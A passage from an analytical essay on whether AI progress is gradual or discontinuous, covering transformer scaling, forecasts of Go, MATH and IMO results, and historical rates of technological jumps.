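If much of the gain did come from the transformer, efficiency could rise smoothly without a steady flow of inventions. Training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and each increase widened the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use one further improvement, called mixture of experts. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

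This concentration supports the discontinuity view in one way, because it means that a single idea can be worth more than years of refinements, and that a smooth average doesn't rule out another such idea. But the most valuable change in a decade delivered most of its benefit gradually, as budgets grew, which counts against that view. Gradualists can therefore still describe progress as smooth, but they have less reason to expect it to continue without growing budgets. If budgets stopped growing, much of what looked like separate algorithmic progress would stop too.

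### A method whose advantage grows with computing power

The transformer's gradual effect follows from the way two power laws cross. Suppose the errors of an old and a new method depend on the computation C used in training:

old error = 4 × C^(−0.1)

new error = 40 × C^(−0.2)

The new method starts with a handicap, since 40 is larger than 4, but its error falls faster as C grows. Setting the two equal gives the crossing point:

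C^(0.2 − 0.1) = 40 / 4, so C = 10^(1/0.1) = 10^10

| Computation | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 10^10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10^12 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 10^14 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

At 10^8 units of computation, a researcher would reasonably reject the new method. At 10^10 the two methods perform equally well, and at 10^12 the new method does as well as the old one would with 100 times the computation.

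How the record changes depends on when developers adopt the new method. Suppose the leading budget grows tenfold a year. If developers switch at the crossing point, the error goes from falling by 21% a year to falling by 37% a year, so the slope changes but the record doesn't jump. If nobody finds the new method until budgets reach 10^12, the error drops at once from 0.25 to 0.16, which the old method would have needed two more years to reach. The record then has a level jump of two years, followed by the faster trend.

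When budgets grow by a constant factor each year, the size of the jump is

years early = (new exponent / old exponent − 1) × years of delay after the crossing

In the example, the ratio of exponents is 2, so each year of delay adds one year to the jump. If the exponents are equal, the lines never cross, so the formula doesn't apply and a better method gives the same gain whenever it arrives. With budgets growing fourfold a year, a twofold gain equals about six months of budget growth.

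The fitted exponents for the real networks are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, a ratio of about 1.4. Each year of delay therefore adds only about 0.4 years to the jump, and even ten years' delay would produce a jump of about four years. The lines cross near 10^13 operations, far below the range in which Gundlach and colleagues fitted them, so the crossing is only a rough indication that the transformer was ahead at any budget that mattered. They estimate its advantage at 2017 budgets at about 77-fold, or roughly three years of growth in budgets. A laboratory that switched its largest training run from an LSTM to a transformer in 2017 could have moved ahead by about three years on text prediction, or by less if LSTMs were improving for other reasons.

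Larger jumps would require long delays in discovering a method, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives reasons to think such delays are both dangerous and unlikely. A method that would cut compute needs by a factor of 3 if researchers found it today might cut them by a factor of 100 if they found it years later, at much larger compute budgets. But its growing advantage would also make it harder to miss. For example, if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at that year's budgets.

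That reasoning works best where many people can afford to experiment at large scale. A method that looks mediocre in small tests may go unused if only a few laboratories can run large tests, or if they have all committed to other methods. Convolutional networks were in a similar position before 2012.

A newcomer with much more money can produce a jump even without a delay in discovery. In the example, suppose everyone in a small field has a budget of 10^9 and uses the old method, with an error of 0.50, because the new method's error at that budget would be 0.63. A company then arrives with a budget of 10^13 and uses the new method to reach an error of 0.10, where the old method would have reached 0.20. DeepMind's entry into computer Go, with over a thousand processors, was somewhat similar. Such a jump is much harder to repeat where the leading developers already spend billions, because a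 newcomer would have to spend ten thousand times as much as they do.

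## Expert surprise and measured trend breaks

AlphaGo astonished some leading experts on computer Go, and writers often cite their reaction as evidence of a jump. But expert surprise and a break in the measured trend can each occur without the other, so there are four possible cases: both, neither, surprise alone, and a trend break alone.

| | Trend break | No clear trend break |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Go, 2015 to 2017 | Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 |
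| Little surprise | Size of the *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Scores on the MATH and MMLU tests, 2023 |

The table uses the *Great Eastern* as its example of a break that informed people saw coming because AI has no clean example. Even the ship example rests on what onlookers at the shipyard could have known rather than on a recorded forecast. The Olympiad's place in the table is also debatable, because there was hardly any trend to break in 2022, when people made the best-known forecasts of it.

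### What a surprise is evidence of

A trend break is only one of the things that can surprise a forecaster. The forecaster may never have looked at the trend, or may have read it correctly but been too confident that it would hold. Surprise is therefore weak evidence of a break unless we know how accurate the forecaster usually is when trends don't break.

A forecaster's record matters more than how astonished they were. As an invented example, suppose experts who answer off the top of their heads are badly wrong after 80% of trend breaks and 60% of smooth stretches. Their surprise multiplies the odds of a break by 80/60, or about 1.3. If a careful panel is badly wrong after 80% of breaks but only 5% of smooth stretches, its surprise multiplies the odds by 16.

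Expert surprise is most useful as evidence when nobody has tracked scores over time. Experts' memories are then the only record of the trend. Experts also have some knowledge of which ideas are working, so an error shared by those who had thought hard about the question is worth taking seriously. Surprise also matters for preparation. If the people responsible for responding to a new capability expected it in ten years and it arrives in two, they will be unready even if the result fits a smooth measured trend.

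### Go experts disagreed with one another

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, said in *Wired* that a victory like AlphaGo's was about a decade away. His estimate became the standard evidence that the result had shocked experts. But about a year before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was five years away at most. Whether AlphaGo's win counts as a surprise therefore depends on which forecast we compare it with.

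Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey expert opinion on computer Go, and he thought claims that the victory was far off arguably rested on "cherry-picked and unscientific expert polls". Before the news of AlphaGo, he and others had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic. He also reports that game AI specialists at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. This conditional forecast was correct. Someone who understood the technology well could still have been surprised because they didn't know that a rich company was about to make the effort.

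The most accurate forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which was only one year too early. This seems to conflict with the finding that Go programs were perhaps eight to ten years ahead of their trend by 2017, because the accuracy of his forecast suggests that the trend held.

Part of the explanation is that the trend slowed after 2011. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015, but doubts it would have been as much as ten years away. Neural networks then produced a jump that more than made up the lost ground. The slowdown and the jump still roughly cancelled out, so the forecast date was right even though progress didn't follow the predicted path. It also matters here whether progress is measured in stones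 or Elo.

The accuracy of an expert's predicted date therefore doesn't prove whether progress was smooth or jumped. Coulom's prediction in *Wired* was wrong, but the evidence that computer Go jumped comes from the ratings and would be just as strong if he had never made it.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

Forecasts of language models are better documented. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of the best scores on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his research group had released. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual figure was 50.3%.

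Their median forecast was that models would pass 50% on MATH by June 2025, so the result came roughly three years early. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high. At least one person had also told him the dataset was pointless because its problems were too far beyond what models could do.

Poor forecasters and Hypermind's interface don't seem to fully explain the miss. The interface limited how wide a range people could enter, which makes any miss look worse. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that faced no such limit. Samotsvety put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its range for 2026, four years after the result. Eli Lifland, a well-regarded forecaster who had entered the Hypermind contest, said the result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile even with a better interface.

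The surprise was real, but MATH scores had hardly any trend to break. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only results available when the forecasters made their predictions came from a version of GPT-2 trained on such problems and from GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had yet reported results from having a model write out its reasoning step by step, or from taking the most common of its many answers. The score of 6.9% therefore mostly reflected how little people had tried. The commenter suggested looking at how fast scores usually rise just after a benchmark appears, and gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Considering such cases would at least have widened the forecasters' range, though the commenter admitted to having the benefit of hindsight.

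Timing also exaggerated the forecasting error. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the measured error for 2022 would have been far smaller, even though the technology was the same.

### A year without a surprise

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Both scores had risen by nearly 20 points in a year, about as much as people who took the previous year's pace seriously had expected.

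He forecast progress on MATH partly by extending trends and partly by listing specific improvements that somebody could make. He thought that training on more mathematical text might add about 5 points and better step-by-step prompting 3 to 5. With other improvements, he reached a total of about 14 points that were "easy to imagine". The actual gain was about 18 by his count. Most of the improvements he listed materialised in some form, but he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. This kind of list partly guards against surprise because it includes progress that researchers have already made possible but haven't yet combined into a record.

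Hypermind's forecasters mispredicted MMLU scores for the second year in a row. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods already in use would give 74.2%, so the forecast could be too low even without a break in the trend.

### The Olympiad bet

The best-known forecast in this dispute is a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. Each man estimated the probability that, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be capable of winning a gold medal under suitable time limits. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. Yudkowsky didn't name a higher number, so Christiano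 treated his probability as exactly 16%.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

To score the bet, we divide the probability one person gave to the outcome by the probability the other gave, and take the logarithm to base 2:

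credit to Yudkowsky for a gold = log2(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

credit to Christiano for no gold = log2(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits

One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, and a reader who had favoured Christiano by four to one would still favour him by two to one. Because both men thought a gold unlikely, a gold shifts the odds much more than no gold would have. Christiano would have needed to win almost eight bets like this to balance one loss.

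Even one bit probably overstates the evidence from this bet. Christiano first wrote that observers should shift their weights by the full factor of two, then moved this to a footnote after a commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question. He agreed that the bet compared the two of them "thinking for a few hours", which is poor evidence about whose picture of AI is right. He also wished they had made many such bets, but they had failed to find other clear disagreements that would be resolved soon enough.

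Yudkowsky didn't predict the gold either. He gave it a 16% chance, and several people commenting on Christiano's post thought it was more likely than that. One of them reported betting the price down from 58% to 40% on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold. The same commenter pointed out that prices on such markets are unreliable when bets tie up a trader's stake for years. Still, anyone who had relied on the market in early 2022 would have been much less surprised by the gold than Yudkowsky or Christiano.

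### Whether the bettors have acknowledged the result

Under Manifold's rules, the question would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano confirmed on Manifold that his criterion was a gold medal for a system built before the contest, and that at that point he would judge only on the 2025 contest. A later commenter on his original post wrote that the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". This is a second-hand report of Christiano's view, and it doesn't mention Yudkowsky's.

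### The forecast about the hardest problem

Christiano had separately given a 4% probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the same four contests. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, he defined it in advance as problem 6, with two exceptions. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things).

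In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Under the rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Under the same rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest in 2025, and it was the only problem that neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved. Christiano's 4% event therefore didn't happen in either year. He gets very little credit for this, because he had given it a 96% chance of not happening and Yudkowsky had offered no number to compare.

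The outcome does support his distinction, though. He considered gold medals a noisy measure because a machine could win one on a lucky set of problems without solving anything really hard. A commenter who had served on the jury of another elite contest made the point more strongly, arguing that in 2015 an AI could have scored 35 points without being remotely able to solve that year's combinatorics problem 6. In 2025, two models did score 35 points without solving problem 6, which was again a combinatorics problem.

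### Why the gold may not have been a jump

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) assessed the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that AI solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. AI had already solved harder problems than these five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and two months before the 2025 contest Google announced that one of its models had solved one rated 30. The 2025 contest therefore had no problem that was beyond what AI could already do but close enough that a new ability would have shown.

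Epoch AI credits the models with reliability. With one submission each, they wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap, which earlier language models couldn't have done dependably. That is progress, but it fits a steady fall in the error rate at least as well as a sudden jump. If the middle problems had been harder, the same models might have missed gold and Yudkowsky might have lost the bet.

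The surprise also shrank before July 2025. AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry had reached silver level a year earlier, with 28 points, although they took longer than students are allowed. Christiano had said in 2022 that a silver wouldn't change his views, and he gave a bronze or silver perhaps a 20% chance, much higher than for a gold. Forecasters who revised their estimates after the silver had less reason to be surprised by a gold than people who had last thought about it in 2022.

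### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his mind. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second might rise because a win would suggest that progress depends more on where people choose to put engineering effort than on gradual scaling. It would also suggest that his error bars were too narrow.

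These are large changes. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, and going from 30% to 50% multiplies them by 2.3. But he added that the changes would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. By his own rule, the result should have raised his probability of a hard takeoff, but by less than 20 points.

He also said the bet had little bearing on whether trends are worth extending, since there was almost no trend here, or on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. By 2025 the field had become crowded, and two rival companies reached the same score in the same week with models that both described as fairly general. A gradualist would expect something like that. In Go in 2016, by contrast, one company was far ahead of everybody else.

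### How forecasting panels did

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting on general questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four concerned AI benchmarks or the Olympiad, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests understanding of long passages.

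| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Under the bet's scoring rule, Yudkowsky's 16% scored 2.8 bits higher than the superforecasters' forecast, nearly three times his margin over Christiano. The AI experts scored almost the same as Christiano. The panel's members had some advantage over both bettors because they gave their forecasts later in 2022, after Minerva's result.

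Many of the superforecasters seem to have missed that result at first. Steinhardt reports that in the tournament's opening stage, the 95th percentile of their forecasts for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. They may have run out of time to look for it. They later raised their forecasts, but their final ones were still too low, even though scores on MATH had just risen by over 40 points in a year. At least one participant had cited Steinhardt's experiment as a warning against underestimating progress.

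The first error came from out-of-date information. The second is harder to classify, but the superforecasters seem to have treated Minerva as a one-off and expected progress to return to a slower pace. Neither error required a new trend break after the forecast.

Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that extended the current trend or a rule that assumed no change, and the median forecast didn't beat the trend rule either. This doesn't show that they should simply have extended a line when forecasting AI, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On MATH, a rule of no change would have failed badly. A straight line through the 2021 and 2022 scores would have reached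 an impossible score of over 100% before the end of 2023, so even the trend rule would have needed some judgement about the shape of the curve.

Later forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results a year later. The starting scores leave out OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which considerably raised the scores on two benchmarks around the time of the survey.

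| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

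The most striking forecast was for FrontierMath, where the median forecaster expected the score to rise from 2% to 40%, and it did. The starting score was already 24% if o3 is included, so the forecast was less bold than it looks. Even so, a rise that would have seemed absurd to forecasters in 2021 surprised hardly anyone at the end of 2025, because by then people expected scores on new benchmarks to rise quickly. This is the closest AI parallel to the *Great Eastern*, though FrontierMath was too new for anyone to say whether the rise broke a trend.

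Growth in task length surprised forecasters again in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's mid-January forecast of the time horizon AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. By early March the forecast already seemed clearly too low, because the best model had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR estimated that the horizon had recently been doubling every 89 days. At that pace, it would grow from its November 2025 level to more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. At the slower pace of the whole series since 2019, it would reach about 20 hours. The forecast was probably much closer to 20 hours than to 100, since a 12-hour horizon in March was enough to make it look too low. If so, the author had discounted fast growth that was already visible in the data, and the forecast could miss without any break in that trend.

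### Remembered surprises are a selected sample

People rarely write about a forecast that turned out fine, so the cases everyone knows overstate how often AI surprises informed people. Suppose excellent forecasters give ranges for 20 unrelated benchmarks, and each score has a 5% chance of landing above its range. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

So even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated, most years would have at least one "shocking" result. Someone who heard only about those results would conclude that the experts understood nothing.

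Forecasters have also overestimated progress many times. In 2022, it was slower than forecast on one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, a test of whether image programs can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI systems achieved. The best-known example is driverless cars, which companies failed for years to launch by the dates they had announced. Outside AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's participants badly overestimated green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

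Benchmark forecasts also tend to miss by less when progress is slower than expected, because a record score can't fall, and smaller misses are easier to forget. When the record on MATH was 6.9% and the forecast was 12.7%, the forecast could be too high by at most 5.8 points, but it could be too low by as much as 87.3. Even if overestimates and underestimates were equally common, the largest errors would all be underestimates.

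The remedy is to count every forecast that people registered in advance. For the AI questions described here, the tally is as follows.

| Forecasts | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, for 2022 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Metaculus, for 2023 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey for 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Nine of the fifteen forecasts were too low and two were too high, so selective memory can't explain the whole pattern. But the fifteen amount to far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because MATH and MMLU each appear three times and a single strong model can set records on several benchmarks at once.

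If progress were usually smooth and occasionally jumped, careful forecasters would be about right most of the time and far too low once in a while. Underestimates year after year are more likely when forecasters keep discounting a fast trend, or when the trend itself keeps getting steeper. Forecasters can learn to stop discounting a fast trend, and the results for 2023 and 2025 suggest that some have.

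## How often technologies jump, and what that says about AI

There are few AI episodes, so it helps to know how often technology of any kind has jumped. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected cases and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the spans of bridges to deaths from syphilis. The table counts the trends with at least one jump, grouped by how many years early the advance came.

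| Size of jump | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 20 | 53% |
| A hundred years or more | 15 | 39% |
| A hundred years or more, and robust | 12 | 32% |

The last row reflects only ten events, because one event can affect several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, the superconductor of 1987, and the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War.

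These jumps look much rarer if we count data points instead of trends. On average, about 1.4% of the new points in a trend were large robust jumps, but they accounted for 14% of the total progress.

Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Grace saw a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect fast progress to continue, as it did in image recognition after 2012.

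### Why the figures are loose upper bounds

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so ordinary trends had little chance of being included. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. It also offered rewards, which Discover magazine put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. It then favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data, and it never finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions. AI Impacts describes the resulting sample as "heavily skewed" towards large jumps.

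The 32% is therefore a share of cases that had already been selected in some way. It can serve as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends contain a large robust jump, so the true figure could be far lower.

AI Impacts may also have undercounted jumps, because it studied some trends for only part of their history and its robustness test may have ruled out some real jumps. Grace came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. One reason was that her group kept finding them where it wasn't particularly looking.

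### Which kinds of metric jump

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they measure the purpose of the activity. A feature is good to have but far from the whole purpose, such as a ship's size. A performance metric roughly measures the purpose itself, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of metric | Trends | With a jump of ten years or more | With a jump of a hundred years or more |
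|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The Paris Gun suggests one reason individual features jump. It sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gunners could hardly aim at anything smaller than a city. Engineers can improve one feature a lot by sacrificing others, but it is much harder to improve overall performance by as much.

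Features can also jump when a new kind of machine has to pass a threshold before it can compete. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners reached around 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing, and by the time they had it, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners. AI Impacts counts that flight as 351 years early for carrying a military payload. Someone who had plotted the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted the jump. It makes sense to track learned methods separately too, because they can improve for years while still below the record, as they did in chess.

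The difference between features and performance is suggestive, but the samples are small. If large jumps were equally likely in both groups of product trends, all eleven would fall among the features by chance less than 1% of the time. But that calculation assumes the trends are independent, which they aren't. For instance, AI Impacts measured the heights of structures in four ways, and the early pyramids caused jumps in all the trends that include them. Six performance trends are also too few to rule out much. Even if 40% of performance metrics had a large jump somewhere, a sample of six would include none of them about 5% of the time.

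Whether a benchmark counts as a performance metric or a feature depends on what someone wants to know. The Elo rating measures nearly the whole purpose of a Go program, and the GDT score nearly the whole purpose of predicting a protein's structure, so people in those fields see them as performance metrics. To someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do most jobs, they are features, and so is a score on a set of puzzles like ARC-AGI-3. Epoch's index is closer to overall performance. The net value of the work that AI does would be closer still to what people care about, but Grace had only three trends of that type. None of them jumped, and she warns that they were especially hard to measure.

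On this classification, the breakdown gives some support to the view that broad AI capability improves gradually. It also suggests that scores on individual benchmarks may well keep jumping.

### Nuclear explosives

People who expect jumps in AI and people who doubt them both use nuclear weapons as an example. Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, which is a doubling every 500 years. The early atomic bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a gain of a little over 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at that pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the trend still give over 3,000 years. People who expect jumps can fairly ask why a single discovery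 couldn't have a similar effect in AI.

Gradualists reply that explosive power per dollar is a better measure than explosive power per kilogram. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946. So the first bombs may not have improved explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hardest for improvements in the things they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find.

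The cost figures are weak evidence. The price of TNT covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb, and AI Impacts has no long price series against which to measure a jump. Cost per ton may also be the wrong measure of military value. With a nuclear weapon, a single aircraft could deliver an explosion equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT, and a government at war would pay a lot for that. Even if the gradualists are right that cost per ton did not jump, that measure would have been little help to anyone preparing for nuclear weapons.

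Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. AI Impacts thinks this was a more important cause of the jump than the chain reaction, which needs a minimum amount of material and is often given as the explanation. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) explains that Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy is about a nuclear pile that goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add fuel. He is comparing the pile to AI that improves itself, so the 7,000-year figure neither supports nor undermines his analogy.

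### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid hand-picking cases. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and used his own judgement to conclude that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. These include aviation, radar, aluminium and the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA. He thought candles had a small jump and roller coasters probably had none.

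Sempere guessed that a third of the big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust ones. That makes 4 out of 50, which he rounded to about 10%. A researcher on the AI Impacts project replied that the two studies covered eight of the same technologies. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of them, all large and robust, so Sempere's guess of a third was at least reasonable.

The survey's weakness is that one person, Sempere, decided what counted as a big jump, without measuring how many years early each advance came. His entry for the transistor credits the MOSFET design with a possible big jump. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, where he posted his full table, replied that growth in computations per dollar hardly changed when the MOSFET arrived in 1959. Another critic thought the exercise was nearly useless for AI, because with enough hindsight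 anyone can find a variable that moved smoothly. This critic preferred to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond, and wondered how continuous progress in large ships had looked to the Aztecs.

A broad technology has more chances to contain a jump than a narrow one, since "robotics" covers far more inventions than "condoms". Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24% of each, but medium jumps in 29% of the broad categories and 10% of the narrow ones.

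For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to about 30%, with a chance of perhaps 2% a year if AI is a technology that jumps at all. He says he didn't do this in a principled way. One commenter accepted 24% as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but put the chance for the question about AI "way lower than 5%". Another pointed out that a jump at any time in AI's development is a much easier target than a jump just as AI becomes generally capable. Sempere's own numbers show how much this matters. The chance of a jump in a particular five-year period is

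0.30 × (1 − 0.98^5) = 2.9%

Much of the apparent disagreement between 30% and under 5% may therefore come from the length of time that each person had in mind.

### An update from AI's own record

AI Impacts' sample has only two AI trends, ImageNet and chess, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress. The sample doesn't include Go, although AI Impacts called Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, a "particularly important" case to check in a list of research projects quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*.

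A simple way to learn from the AI record is to treat each field where a learned method took over as a trial, and each jump of at least ten years as a success. The rule of succession then gives the chance of a success on the next trial:

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Five fields have enough data to judge: image recognition, Go, protein structure, chess and translation. Translation counts as having no jump because its standard score showed no visible one. Measured one step at a time against recent trends, none of the five fields jumped by as much as ten years of progress, so the estimate is 1/7, or 14%. The table shows how other choices change this estimate.

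| Choice | Successes | Trials | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year cut-off, single steps | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| Go's whole lead by 2017 counts as ten years | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| The same, with proteins measured against the longer trend | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| Five-year cut-off, single steps | 1 to 3 | 5 | 29% to 57% |
| Hundred-year cut-off, single steps | 0 | 5 | 14% |
| Only images, Go and proteins, with Go as ten years | 1 | 3 | 40% |
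| Twenty more fields without a jump, with Go as ten years | 1 | 25 | 7% |

The Go estimate alone doubles the answer, and Go is close to the threshold, at 8 to 10 years after deductions. Adding up Go's steps is also a little unfair unless we do the same for other fields. Image recognition was about 18 years ahead of its old trend by 2015, so counting the whole lead in both fields would again give 43%.

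The last two rows matter at least as much, because the famous cases are a selected sample and nobody knows how many other fields changed methods without a jump. The figure of twenty is invented, but it isn't absurd given how many separate tasks AI researchers work on.

The 14% for a hundred-year jump looks implausible, and it would be the same for a jump of ten thousand years. With no successes, the estimate comes from the formula's starting assumption of 50%, which is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. That is close to AI Impacts' 53% for jumps of ten years or more, but AI Impacts chose its trends because they looked jumpy. If we start from Sempere's 24% instead, with the same weight, the first two rows fall to 7% and 21%.

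Each figure in the table is the probability that the next AI field to switch to a learned method will jump by at least the stated number of years on its main score, assuming the field is found and measured in the same way as the earlier ones. The figures don't give the probability that general AI will arrive in a jump, or that a jump will happen in any given year. Five trials also leave the probabilities in the table very uncertain. With one success and the rule's usual starting assumption, the central 90% interval runs from 6% to 58%.

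### How much AlphaZero should count

Some people regard AlphaZero as a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether it was, or whether anyone had previously worked on that ability. But the group argued that if AlphaZero was the only jump among recent advances on many fronts, it should raise expectations of further jumps only modestly, and it wouldn't indicate where the next one might be.

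The rule of succession gives the same result when there are many trials. With 100 fronts, going from no jumps to one raises the estimate from about 1% to 2%. The rise in the table is larger, from 14% to 29%, because there are only five trials.

A jump of at least ten years on a metric people were already working to improve would be stronger evidence. AI Impacts thinks it would also suggest that the popular belief in AI jumps is well founded, even if nobody has yet given a good argument for it. AlphaFold 2 nearly qualifies, but whether its lead reached ten years depends on where the trend starts. AI Impacts formed its sceptical view when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years in any technology. It later counted 88, so its initial estimate of how often technologies jump was probably too low.

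### What AI should be compared with

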